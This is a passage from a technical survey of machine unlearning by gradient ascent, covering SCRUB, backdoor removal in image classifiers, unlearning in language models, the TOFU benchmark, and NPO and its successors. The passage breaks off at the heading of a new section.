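The weighting also determines whether training settles, and where. In the example with A and B, where A is the data to forget, p = 0.9 leads to w = −1.25 and p = 0.75 to w = −2, while at p = 0.5 the parameter decreases forever. All three overshoot the retrained model, which is at w = −1. This happens in general because the retain loss has no gradient at the retrained model's minimum, so any gradient left on the forget set pushes the model further. A good result therefore depends on stopping at the right time as well as on p.

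### SCRUB: alternating phases and rewinding

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, tried to make this combination work reliably. In their method, SCRUB, the original model serves as a fixed "teacher" and a copy of it, the "student", learns to agree with the teacher on the retain set and to disagree with it on the forget set. They measure disagreement by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and has no upper limit. The student minimises

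α D_r + γ L_r − D_f

where D_r and D_f are the average divergences from the teacher on the retain and forget sets, L_r is the usual retain loss, and α and γ are weights.

When Kurmanji and colleagues optimised all the terms together, the loss oscillated. They switched to alternating one epoch of ascent on the forget set with one epoch of descent on the retain set, then finished with several more epochs of descent to repair any damage. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) used forget steps only in the first 200 of 1,000 steps, and still needed a lower learning rate to keep SCRUB stable.

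How much a model should forget depends on the purpose. For harmful biases or wrong labels, Kurmanji and colleagues want the model never to give the old answer. For privacy, they want its error on the deleted data to match that of a model retrained without that data, since an unusually high error reveals which data was deleted. Their "rewinding" procedure estimates the right error without retraining. It saves the model after every epoch and measures the final model's error on unseen images of the same kind as the forget set. It then picks the saved model whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. If the final model gets 15% of unseen cat photographs wrong, the procedure picks the saved model that gets about 15% of the forgotten cat photographs wrong.

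The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a simple membership inference attack on CIFAR-10. The attacker tries to distinguish forgotten images from images the model never saw, so 50% is ideal. The models are ResNets, and NegGrad+ is the paper's tuned version of gradient difference.

| Model | Whole class forgotten | 100 images of a class forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.1 | 65.3 |
| Retrained | 49.3 | 54.0 |
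| NegGrad+ | 69.6 | 66.7 |
| SCRUB | 52.2 | 78.0 |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 52.2 | 58.7 |

Without rewinding, SCRUB made the 100 images easier to identify than they were before the deletion attempt. Rewinding removed most of what made them identifiable. With a different network, SCRUB scored 54.3% on the same task and rewinding was not needed.

SCRUB was also good at removing the effects of wrong labels. Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the labels of 100 training images from two classes, then used those images as the forget set. The original ResNet confused the two classes on 92 of 200 test images. The number of confused images fell to 69 after gradient difference, 20 after SCRUB and 18 after retraining.

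Di and colleagues obtained much weaker results for SCRUB on random data. It forgot a whole class completely, but on a random tenth of CIFAR-10 its forget error was 0.70%, barely above that of plain ascent. SCRUB has no theoretical guarantee, and its success in one setting is evidently a poor predictor of its success in another.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images so that the model learns to associate it with a class the attacker has chosen. The trained model behaves normally unless an image contains the trigger, in which case it predicts that class. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) used gradient ascent twice to train a clean model on such data without knowing which images were poisoned.

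Their method relies on the observation that networks learn triggers much faster than ordinary images. For six of the nine attacks they examined, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, they minimise

sign(L_i − 0.5) × L_i

for each image i. This has the same gradient as iFlood with a flood level of 0.5. It holds the losses of ordinary images near 0.5, while poisoned images still tend to fall below that level because the model learns them so quickly. The 1% of images with the lowest losses then become the forget set. Li and colleagues found that picking out poisoned images by their loss worked poorly without the floor, and that ordinary flooding also worked well for this purpose.

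For the remaining 80 epochs, training uses gradient difference, with ascent on the isolated 1% and descent on everything else. If 10% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, the model still descends on at least 4,500 poisoned images. Even so, the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. Accuracy on clean images was 84.8%, against 83.6% without the defence. The success rate also fell from over 99% to 7.3% on traffic signs and to 6.0% on a subset of ImageNet.

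Gradient ascent is easier to use for removing a backdoor than for deleting private data. The user wants the trigger never to produce the attacker's label, so a very high loss is desirable. The isolated images also share one pattern, so breaking its link with the label affects the other poisoned images too. One standard attack still succeeded 11.2% of the time after retraining without the 20% of images with the lowest losses, compared with 3.0% after the ascent method. Some poisoned images probably remained in the retraining data, and as few as 50 are enough for certain attacks.

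The method works less well when the trigger resembles natural variation. An attack that blends a second picture into the whole image still succeeded 16% to 25% of the time across the three data sets. When 70% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, two of the four attacks tested succeeded more than 60% of the time.

### Language models and a threshold for forgetting

Jang and colleagues believed they were the first to make a language model unlearn specific sequences of text. They used GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and chose 200-token passages that other researchers had found easy to extract from these models. They applied plain gradient ascent to the cross-entropy loss of 32 passages at a time, with no retain term.

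Jang and colleagues' main addition was a stopping rule based on two measures. Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens in a passage for which the model's top prediction is correct. Extraction likelihood is the share of ten-token runs in the model's continuation that also occur in the real text, averaged over starting points throughout the passage. They measured both on 10,000 passages that the model had not seen in training and used the averages as thresholds. Ascent stops once both averages for the 32 passages to be forgotten are below their thresholds.

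The table gives the results before and after unlearning, averaged over five random selections of passages. All figures except the epochs are percentages. The benchmark column is the average accuracy on nine tests of language and reasoning, and the dialogue column is the average word-overlap score (F1) on four tests of conversation.

| Model | Extraction likelihood (threshold) | Memorisation accuracy (threshold) | Benchmarks | Dialogue | Epochs |
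|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9 → 1.0 (5.0) | 77.4 → 27.4 (29.9) | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6 → 1.9 (5.7) | 92.2 → 30.4 (33.3) | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4 → 1.6 (5.5) | 93.4 → 31.0 (34.0) | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.8 |

The larger models forgot in fewer epochs and were damaged less. But the benchmarks alone understate the damage, since the middle-sized model lost only 0.1 points on them but a quarter of its dialogue score. Most of the benchmarks are multiple choice, and a model may still do well on those after its ability to write has declined.

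The damage to the model also depended on the amount and type of text. Unlearning 128 passages at once substantially damaged even the largest model, whereas unlearning the same passages in four successive groups of 32 did almost no harm. Passages from earlier groups stayed forgotten, and later groups took less time. In a separate test on the middle model, ten epochs of unlearning on eight passages lowered the benchmark average by 0.4 points when the passages came from Enron emails and by 4.5 points when they came from patents.

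A threshold based on unseen text is a sensible way to decide when to stop without a retrained model, but it sets only an upper limit. The extraction likelihoods ended at a third of the threshold or less, which counts as success but could reveal that the text had been in the training data. SCRUB had the same privacy risk before rewinding. The threshold is also an average over all kinds of text. In one example, a model that had memorised a list of a publisher's international addresses continued it after unlearning with "Level one: Just right. Level two: Great." A model that had never seen the list would probably have attempted another address.

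### Random answers and a penalty for drift

Yao and colleagues instead aimed to stop a model from giving harmful answers, and they accepted blank or meaningless replies to harmful prompts. They explicitly did not try to match a retrained model. They preferred gradient ascent because it needs only examples of bad answers, which are cheaper to collect than good ones.

In Yao and colleagues' first experiments with OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the loss was a poor guide to behaviour. After about 200 mini-batches of ascent, the loss on the harmful answers had risen above 60, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 10⁻²⁶, but the model still gave harmful replies. The loss covers only the recorded wording, so the model had probably switched to other harmful wordings. After about 1,000 mini-batches, it answered the harmful prompts with only whitespace. In a run that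 Yao and colleagues present as a failure, the model also gave nonsensical answers to ordinary questions, an early sign of the catastrophic collapse that later work studied more closely.

They therefore added two terms to the update:

θ ← θ + ε₁∇L_f − ε₂∇L_random − ε₃∇D_normal

The update raises L_f, the loss on the harmful answers, and lowers L_random, the loss on randomly chosen, unrelated answers to the same prompts. Lowering L_random trains the model to produce specific alternative answers, which ascent alone cannot do. D_normal, the KL divergence between the original and current models on ordinary prompts, penalises drift. The weights ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ balance the three terms.

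Unlike the retain loss in gradient difference, the drift penalty compares the model with its earlier version and needs no correct answers. Its gradient is zero at first, because the two models are identical, and it opposes ascent only after the model's ordinary answers have begun to change. Maini and colleagues later tested ascent with this kind of penalty but without the random answers. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) lists the same combination among its standard baselines, along with plain ascent and gradient difference.

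Yao and colleagues report better alignment than reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training models to give preferred answers, in 2% of the computing time. The comparison favours their method because it only has to prevent harmful output, not teach the model helpful replies. They also argue that large language models have enough capacity to tolerate ascent that would wreck a small classifier. Jang and colleagues' results partly support this, but their runs stopped when the passages became about as hard to predict as unseen text, long before the loss reached 60.

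## Collapse in language models and a slower form of ascent, 2024

Early experiments on language models had shown that gradient ascent could make a model forget but could also ruin it. They had not compared the results with a retrained model, a comparison that the TOFU benchmark made easier in 2024. Zhang and colleagues used TOFU to follow ascent almost step by step, and named its usual outcome "catastrophic collapse". They also proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO), a loss that pushes the model in the same direction as ascent, but less strongly as an answer becomes improbable.

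### The TOFU benchmark

To build TOFU, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They specified details such as each author's birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' jobs in advance, because in a trial without them GPT-4 gave most authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". Since the authors don't exist, a model can only learn about them from fine-tuning on TOFU. The three standard tasks are to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10% of the data), which means 40, 200 or 400 questions.

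Model utility, one of the benchmark's two main scores, measures how well the model does what it should still be able to do. It combines three measures (the probability of the right answer, word overlap with it, and a preference for true answers over false ones) on three sets of questions, about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. The score is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so one very low result lowers it sharply. Eight results of 0.8 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.71 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

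Forget quality compares the unlearned model with a retrained one on the forget set. It starts from the truth ratio, which for each question is

truth ratio = average probability of five false answers / probability of a true answer

Each probability is raised to the power of one over the number of tokens in the answer, to adjust for length. The true answer is a paraphrase, because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the original wording. For a question about which genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in, the true answer is historical fiction and one false answer is romance. A model that has learned about the author should have a truth ratio well below 1.

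Each model has one truth ratio per question, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two resulting distributions. It finds the largest gap D between their cumulative curves, then calculates how often a gap at least that large would occur by chance if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality. For a forget set of n questions, *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

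forget quality ≈ 2e^(−nD²)

On the 10% task, a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on all the authors had a forget quality of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Comparisons between models that had never seen the forgotten authors gave values from 0.77 to 0.99. Zhang and colleagues counted anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

That threshold is easier to meet with a small forget set. A gap of 0.2 gives a forget quality of 0.40 with 40 questions but 2 × 10⁻⁷ with 400. A high forget quality also shows only that the test found no difference in one statistic.

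*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve measures on 30 models that had learned the forget set in various forms and 30 that had not. The truth ratio separated the two groups best, with an AUC of 0.95, but this measure depends on the wording of the answers. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used ascent to try to remove 1% of TOFU from Llama-3.1-8B. Forget quality rose from about 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁵, an apparent improvement, but in the paper's examples the model still gave the original answers word for word. With the original answers in place of the paraphrases, forget quality was 10⁻³¹.

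Maini and colleagues pointed out a different weakness, which is that a model that produces gibberish may assign similarly low probabilities to true and false answers, and this can give it the same truth ratios as a retrained model. Its low utility would reveal the problem, so they insist on reading the two scores together. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses both scores and selects models by the harmonic mean of the two.

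### How the collapse unfolds

Maini and colleagues tested plain ascent, gradient difference, ascent with a penalty for drift on the retain set, and training the model to answer "I don't know". None worked. On the 1% task, forget quality for Llama-2-7B never exceeded 0.01. On the larger tasks, the models that scored well on forgetting were no longer usable. Some began to produce gibberish after only two epochs, even with retained data in the objective. One answer about an author's career starts sensibly and then degenerates into "running running running".

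The damage was worst for material similar to what was forgotten. When gradient difference removed ten of the invented authors, word overlap with the right answers fell sharply for the other invented authors and less for real ones. Answers about general facts hardly changed. The model had learned all the invented authors at the same time and in the same format, so it is not surprising that it could not easily forget only some of them.

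Zhang and colleagues ran ascent for ten epochs on Llama-2-7B-chat, a version of the same model tuned for conversation, and averaged the results over five runs. Utility soon fell to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell, while the model's predictions moved rapidly away from those of the original model and its answers turned into gibberish. On the 1% task, where they measured forget quality after every update, it peaked at the sixth step under both plain ascent and gradient difference, then declined drastically. On the 5% and 10% tasks, it peaked below 0.05 and then dropped to a tiny fraction of that.

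Forget quality falls even as the model loses the data, because the score measures similarity to a retrained model and ascent carries the model past that point. Suppose the loss per token has risen to 60 on a true answer and 55 on the false ones. The model would never produce any of these answers, but its truth ratio is e⁵, or about 148, far from anything a retrained model would show. Whether a collapsed model passes the test therefore depends on how evenly ascent has raised the loss on the true and false answers. This may be why Maini and colleagues found some ascent models with high forget quality on the 5% task and Zhang and colleagues found none.

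Ascent also destroys answers that it never trained on. Cho and colleagues asked several models about the profession of an invented author's father. Models that had never seen this author still answered with ordinary jobs. One of them gave "a professional videographer" a total loss of 1.2, a probability of about 0.3. After five epochs of ascent on the 10% task, the loss on the same answer was 1,856, and after gradient difference it was 1,520. The ascent model did not name a job at all and instead repeated the word "narratives".

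### Why stopping early is a poor remedy

The 1% task has 40 questions and each update uses 32, so ten epochs contain only 10 to 20 steps. A peak at the sixth step therefore leaves very little room for error in choosing when to stop. The best stopping point also varies between forget sets, and choosing it by forget quality requires a retrained model.

On the larger tasks, ascent never reached 0.05 at any point that Zhang and colleagues measured, so even a perfect choice would not have been enough. One likely reason is that different answers need different amounts of ascent, as in the one-logit example. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) reports the same difficulties with image classifiers, where ascent had no clear stopping criterion and was extremely sensitive to its settings.

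The problem persists in newer models. In 2026, Yin and colleagues tested 14 unlearning methods on Llama 3 models of three sizes. Only one of the 42 combinations pushed the forgotten answers as far down as they are in a retrained model. It was gradient difference on the largest model, whose general ability had collapsed.

### From preferences to negative preferences

NPO comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training chat models on human preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked which of the two they prefer. The older approach first trains a separate model to predict a reward r for each answer, then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from a fixed reference model. A setting β controls how strongly the language model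 is kept near the reference. DPO removes the separate reward model in three steps.

The first step is to write down the best possible solution to this trade-off. It gives each answer the probability

p = p_ref × e^(r/β) / Z

where p_ref is the answer's probability under the reference model and Z makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r = β ln(p/p_ref) + β ln Z

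An answer's reward can therefore be read off from how much more probable it has become. The last step uses the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the chance that a person prefers answer w to answer l is σ(r_w − r_l), where σ is the sigmoid function. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so Z cancels, and the loss is

L_DPO = −ln σ(β ln(p_w/p_w,ref) − β ln(p_l/p_l,ref))

Lowering this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. A weight on the gradient shrinks once the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weight could make the language model degenerate, much like the collapse under gradient ascent.

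In unlearning there is an answer to avoid but no preferred answer to put in its place. Zhang and colleagues therefore left out the term for w and multiplied the result by a constant:

L_NPO = −(2/β) ln σ(−β ln(p/p_ref)) = (2/β) ln(1 + (p/p_ref)^β)

Here p is the current probability of an answer in the forget set, p_ref is its probability before unlearning, and the loss is averaged over the forget set.

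This step is an analogy rather than a derivation, because with only one answer nothing cancels Z, and NPO leaves it out. Up to the constant, though, the formula is exactly what DPO gives if the preferred answer is an imaginary one whose probability never changes. Like plain ascent, NPO does not specify what should replace the forgotten answer.

### The weight on the gradient

Differentiating the NPO loss gives the update

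θ ← θ + ηW∇L, with W = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

where L is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the answer. Apart from W, this is gradient ascent. At the start p equals p_ref, so W is 1 and the first step is identical to an ascent step. As p falls, W falls towards zero, which makes NPO a saturating loss: its push fades as the unwanted answer becomes improbable. The table shows how fast this happens.

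| p as a fraction of p_ref | W, β = 1 | W, β = 0.5 | W, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 1/100 | 0.020 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.002 | 0.40 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a 20-token answer becomes about a million times less likely when each token becomes half as likely. At that point, NPO with β = 1 would almost stop pushing the answer's probability down, while with β = 0.1 it still pushes at 40% of full strength.

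As β approaches 0, W approaches 1 for every answer and NPO turns into plain ascent. This also follows from the loss, (2/β) ln(1 + e^(βR)) with R = ln(p/p_ref), which is approximately (2/β) ln 2 + R when β is small. The first term doesn't depend on the model, and minimising R means minimising the log-probability of the answer, which is what ascent does. The two losses differ most once the answer has become very unlikely. Ascent can keep lowering its objective without limit, but the NPO loss cannot go below zero. At β = 1 the NPO loss starts at 1.39, so it can fall by at most that amount.

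*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) examined how each method's gradients affect forgotten and retained data, and attributed NPO's advantage over ascent mainly to this weight. NPO forgot less strongly than ascent but did much less harm to what the model should keep. With a small β, it behaved more like ascent and lost some of this protection.

### One logit again

In the one-logit example, training brought the logit to 4, so p_ref is 0.982. With a step size of 1, each ascent step lowers the logit by 1 − p, and each NPO step lowers it by (1 − p)W. The table uses β = 1 and the same continuous-time approximation as before.

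| Logit z | Push, ascent | Push, NPO | Steps so far, ascent | Steps so far, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.337 | 57.6 | 59.5 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.191 | 60.5 | 66.5 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.013 | 63.6 | 140 |
| −10 | 1.000 | 0.00009 | 68.6 | 10,890 |

The two methods take nearly the same time to reach 0, where the model favours neither outcome. Going from 0 to −10 takes about 10,800 steps with NPO, compared with 11 with gradient ascent. With NPO, each further unit takes roughly 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

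This makes a mistake in timing less harmful. If the retrained model's logit is −1 (a probability of 0.27), NPO reaches it after about 62 steps. Running NPO 10% too long lowers the probability to 0.085, whereas the same mistake with ascent lowers it to 0.0014. However, NPO's weight depends on the original model's probability, not the retrained model's, so it would slow down at −1 even if that were the wrong place to stop. If the retrained model's logit were 0, NPO would pass it almost as fast as ascent does.

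The slowdown depends strongly on β. With β = 0.1, going from 0 to −10 takes only about 15 steps, hardly more than with ascent. A small β slows ascent noticeably only when the probability ratio becomes extreme, as it does for long answers.

### Linear and logarithmic divergence

Zhang and colleagues proved that this difference in speed also holds for logistic regression, a two-class model in which the logit is a weighted sum of the inputs. They measured how far unlearning moves the logits of the n forgotten examples from their starting values, treating the n changes as one vector and taking its length. After t steps with step size η, this distance lies within the following limits:

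ascent: between C₁ηt/√n and C₂ηt/√n

NPO: between C₃√n ln(C₄ηt/n + 1) and C₃√n ln(C₅ηt/n + 1)

The C's are positive and do not depend on t. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, and with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Doubling the length of a long run roughly doubles the distance under ascent, but adds only a roughly fixed amount under NPO.

The logit z falls logarithmically because of the weight W. Once an answer is improbable, p is close to e^z, so W and the rate at which the logit falls are both roughly proportional to e^(βz). The logit therefore falls like −(1/β) ln t, so a smaller β again allows faster drift.

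The theorem requires at least as many input dimensions as forgotten examples, and inputs that are linearly independent and almost orthogonal. Input lengths must lie between two positive bounds, the starting parameters must be bounded, and for NPO the step size can be at most 1. Near-orthogonality is the most restrictive condition because it means that unlearning one example hardly affects the others. In a language model, much of the damage occurs because forgotten and retained answers share parameters, so the theorem leaves out the interaction that makes collapse harmful. It also doesn't cover the retain set. It does establish that NPO slows ascent but never stops it.

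### A small experiment with a known answer

Zhang and colleagues next tested the methods on artificial data, where retraining is easy. The forget set had 200 points and the retain set 1,000, each with 16 coordinates and one of two labels. In one version the two sets formed separate clouds, and in the other they overlapped completely. The model passed each point through a fixed random layer and learned 128 weights to apply to the output. After every unlearning step, Zhang and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the retrained model's on each set, where a perfect result would be zero on both.

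With separate clouds, the distances started at 1.70 on the forget set and 0.02 on the retain set. Within 1,200 of the 2,000 steps, every method except one that trained on random labels for the forget set had brought the forget-set distance below 0.005. The methods differed mainly on the retain set, where the distance kept growing under plain ascent and gradient difference but rose slowly and then levelled off when either NPO or DPO was combined with a retain loss.

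NPO combined with a retain loss had the best trade-off overall, and NPO alone beat ascent alone. When the clouds overlapped, the combination again came closest to the retrained model. NPO's tuned learning rate was 10 times that of ascent with separate clouds and 500 times with overlapping ones, because ascent needed the lower rate to stay stable for 2,000 steps. NPO's advantage therefore did not come from taking smaller steps from the start.

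### NPO on TOFU

On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues compared NPO with ascent, DPO and "I don't know" training, with and without terms to protect the retain set. They reported each method's results at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, averaged over five runs.

On the 1% task, some of the older methods also passed 0.05, but NPO had almost perfect forget quality and similar utility. On the 5% task, only versions of NPO passed. On the 10% task, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed while keeping most of the model's utility.

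Choosing the best epoch makes every method look better than it would in practice, since a real user could not measure forget quality. This matters less for NPO, whose forget quality rose for several epochs and then levelled off, so stopping at a slightly wrong time would have produced much the same model.

The model trained with NPO and a retain loss answered questions about a forgotten author fluently and in the usual format but with the wrong facts, much as a retrained model would. It still answered other questions correctly. Models trained with ascent tended to repeat words, and models trained to answer that they don't know also gave that answer to common-sense questions.

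Later tests broadly support the ranking. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), NPO and the paper's own method were the only methods to reach meaningful forget quality on the 10% task with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter model, NPO had the best forget quality.

### What the retain loss contributes

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5 on the 10% task. Increasing the weight up to 2 improved both utility and forget quality, which surprised them because one would expect a retain loss to protect utility at the expense of forgetting. Beyond 2, utility continued to rise but forget quality declined.

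They explain this by saying that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes its content. Questions about the retained authors have answers in the same format as questions about the forgotten ones, so training on them keeps the model answering "What is her father's job?" with a sentence about a job. This is a conjecture, but it fits how TOFU measures forgetting, which is by comparison with a retrained model. The retrained model has learned the format but not the facts, so a model that has lost both is further from it than one that has lost only the facts.

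It also helps explain why the same retain loss did so little for gradient difference. In that method, the push on a forgotten answer never fades, so the retain loss has to counteract it until the end of training. Under NPO the push fades, and the retain loss gradually becomes the larger influence.

The balance between the two terms mattered more as the forget set grew. With equal weights, NPO plus a retain loss was the only method whose forget quality passed 0.05 when forgetting 20% or 30% of the authors. At 50% its forget quality was about 0.001, still well ahead of the others. Zhang and colleagues then raised the weight of the retain loss to 5 for the 50% task and to 12 for a 90% task. In both cases forget quality passed 0.05 and utility stayed above 0.55.

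These runs are an impressive test of stability, because they involve far more ascent than the standard tasks, but they are less useful as a guide to practice. For all tasks above 10%, forget quality was computed on the questions of the standard 10% task, as a sample of the whole forget set. Unlearning 90% of TOFU also takes more work than retraining. Ten epochs over the 3,600 forgotten questions require 36,000 question passes, whereas retraining for five epochs on the remaining 400 requires 2,000.

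### Slower, but still ascent

The NPO loss reaches zero only when the forgotten answer has a probability of zero, which finite logits cannot produce, so training can always push the probability lower. *Opt-Out* (2024), which tried to remove everything a model knew about particular people, found NPO much more stable than ascent, but the model still degraded and collapsed when trained on the forget set alone.

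The optimiser may be partly responsible, because AdamW's rescaling of updates can make a faded gradient strong again over a long run. A retain loss also helps here, since its gradient keeps the total gradient from becoming small. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the learning rate also declined steadily after the first epoch, which would have helped any method to settle.

*UPCORE* (2025) reports that NPO, the slower form of ascent, needed many more epochs than plain ascent to reduce the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones. The extra training is reasonable if the alternative is a ruined model, but it weakens the main argument for ascent, which is that it needs little compute.

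The slower drift also doesn't necessarily end near the retrained model. Cho and colleagues found that after NPO, the sentence about the videographer had a loss of 25.1. This was far lower than the 1,856 after ascent, but the retrained model's loss was 1.2, and the NPO model's answers to the question were long and incoherent. Dorna and colleagues gave each method the same number of tuning runs on the 10% task and scored how completely it had removed the forgotten material, on a scale where the retrained model gets 0.31. Gradient difference scored 0.97 and NPO 0.52, so both removed more than retraining did.

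## Bounded forgetting losses and what they leave behind, 2024 to 2026

NPO slows gradient ascent but gives it no end point. Later methods restrain ascent further by reducing the weight of the forgetting loss, bounding the parameters, or changing the direction of each step. They usually damage the model less than plain ascent does. However, Yin and colleagues found in 2026 that almost all of the fourteen methods they tested stopped too early, leaving the correct answer ranked higher in the model's predictions than it would be after retraining.

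### Weights based on length and confidence

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, blamed some of NPO's faults on its reference model, which is the model before unlearning. Because of it, NPO's weight starts at 1 for every answer, whether the model has memorised it perfectly or barely knows it, and the first epoch is much like plain ascent. Their method, SimNPO, drops the reference model and takes the answer's length into account:

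L_SimNPO = (2/β) ln(1 + p^(β/n))

where p is the probability of the whole answer and n is its number of tokens. The gradient is an ascent gradient with the weight

W = (1/n) × 2q^β / (1 + q^β), with q = p^(1/n)

Here q is the typical probability of a single token in the answer. SimNPO equals NPO with the reference probability set to 1 for every answer, β replaced by β/n, and the resulting loss divided by n.

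With β = 2, a 10-token answer with q = 0.9 starts with a weight of 0.090, and a 40-token answer with q = 0.6 starts with 0.013. Much of that difference comes from dividing by n. An answer's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so dividing by n averages it and stops long answers from dominating. The rest comes from the model's confidence, which gives better-memorised answers a larger weight.

On the 5% TOFU task, SimNPO raised forget quality from NPO's 0.79 to 0.99 and utility from 0.57 to 0.58. The improvement in forget quality is smaller than it looks. It corresponds to a drop from about 0.065 to 0.045 in the largest gap between the two truth-ratio curves, or four of the 200 questions. The evidence that NPO is worse at forgetting short answers is weak for the same reason. NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half, which corresponds to a difference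 of about two questions in 100.

Fan and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained a small GPT-2 model on random sequences of states and then made it forget some of them. The sequences to be forgotten were 5 states long in one group and 20 in the other. By the time the model had forgotten the short sequences to the same degree as a retrained model, NPO had damaged its performance on the retained sequences more than SimNPO had.

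The differences were also larger on MUSE, a benchmark in which models have to forget news articles or books. After forgetting the books, the model scored 48 for retained knowledge with SimNPO and 24 with NPO, compared with 75 after retraining. On news, the score for knowledge the model was meant to forget fell from 63 to 57 with NPO and to 45 with SimNPO, compared with 33 after retraining. Both methods left too much of this knowledge in place, even though they cut word-for-word recall to less than 3, far below the retrained model's 21.

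Weighted ascent, proposed in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, sets the weight separately for each token. To weaken plain ascent's push on tokens that are already improbable, it minimises

Σ_i w_i ln p_i, with w_i = p_i^α

where p_i is the probability of the i-th token. If the weight is held fixed while the gradient is taken, the push on a token's logit is p^α(1 − p). With α = 5, the push is 0.059 at a probability of 0.9, 0.016 at 0.5 and 0.000009 at 0.1. The corresponding values for plain ascent are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. In effect, every token gets its own early stopping.

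NPO, by contrast, uses one weight for the whole answer, so a single very improbable token can stop the loss from lowering the probability of all the others. The same paper therefore tested a token-wise NPO, a gradual form of token selection that gives each token its own weight. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on the 10% TOFU task, with a penalty for drift on retained data. The two memorisation columns give a score for how much of the original text the model still holds.

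| Method | Memorisation, retained | Memorisation, forgotten | Utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 10^−44 |
| Ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10^−21 |
| NPO | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 10^−12 |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 10^−13 |
| Weighted ascent | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 10^−25 |

Weighted ascent removed more of the forgotten text than NPO and kept five times as much of the retained text. But its forget quality was worse, so its answers were easier to tell apart from a retrained model's. On the 5% task with the smaller Phi-1.5 model, weighted ascent had the better forget quality, about 0.05 compared with 10^−8 for NPO. The paper's stated goal is to remove as much as possible, which may not bring a model closer to the retrained one.

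### Bounding the adapters

Garg and colleagues left the loss alone and limited the weights. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it. Their version passes that product through a bounded function before adding it:

ordinary LoRA: W = W₀ + ABᵀ

bounded version: W = W₀ + sin(ωABᵀ)

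The sine, whose frequency ω is fixed, acts on each entry separately, so no weight can move by more than 1. The paper also tests tanh, another bounded function. Applying either function to W₀ itself would destroy what the model had learned in pretraining, so the method needs separate adapters. It bounds only the adapters in the feedforward layers, where weights and gradients grew most.

On the 10% TOFU task with Phi-1.5, the gradient norm under gradient difference rose to about 100,000 within 1,000 iterations with ordinary LoRA, but stayed between 10 and 100 with the sine. The sine also raised forget quality from 10^−15 to 0.94 and utility from 0.28 to 0.52, which matches the retrained model's utility. With tanh, forget quality was 0.34 and utility was 0.49. Garg and colleagues describe the result as about three orders of magnitude better than the strongest competing method, but their table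 includes an existing LoRA method, ME+GD, with a forget quality of 0.79 and a utility of 0.52.

The experiments support the method better than the theory does. The theorem on growing weights covers only an ordinary multilayer network trained with ascent alone. A language model normalises the inputs to its last layer, so if LoRA leaves that layer frozen, the logits already have an upper limit. The new limit is also loose, since a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 has a norm of 1,000. The sine's effect on the gradients may matter as much as the bound.

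Bounded weights also don't determine how much a model forgets, as the capped Hopfield networks had already shown. On MUSE news, the sine version trained stably but still forgot too much. It scored 5 on the knowledge it was meant to forget, compared with 33 for the retrained model, and 42 on the knowledge it was meant to keep, compared with 55 for the retrained model.

### Changing the direction of the step

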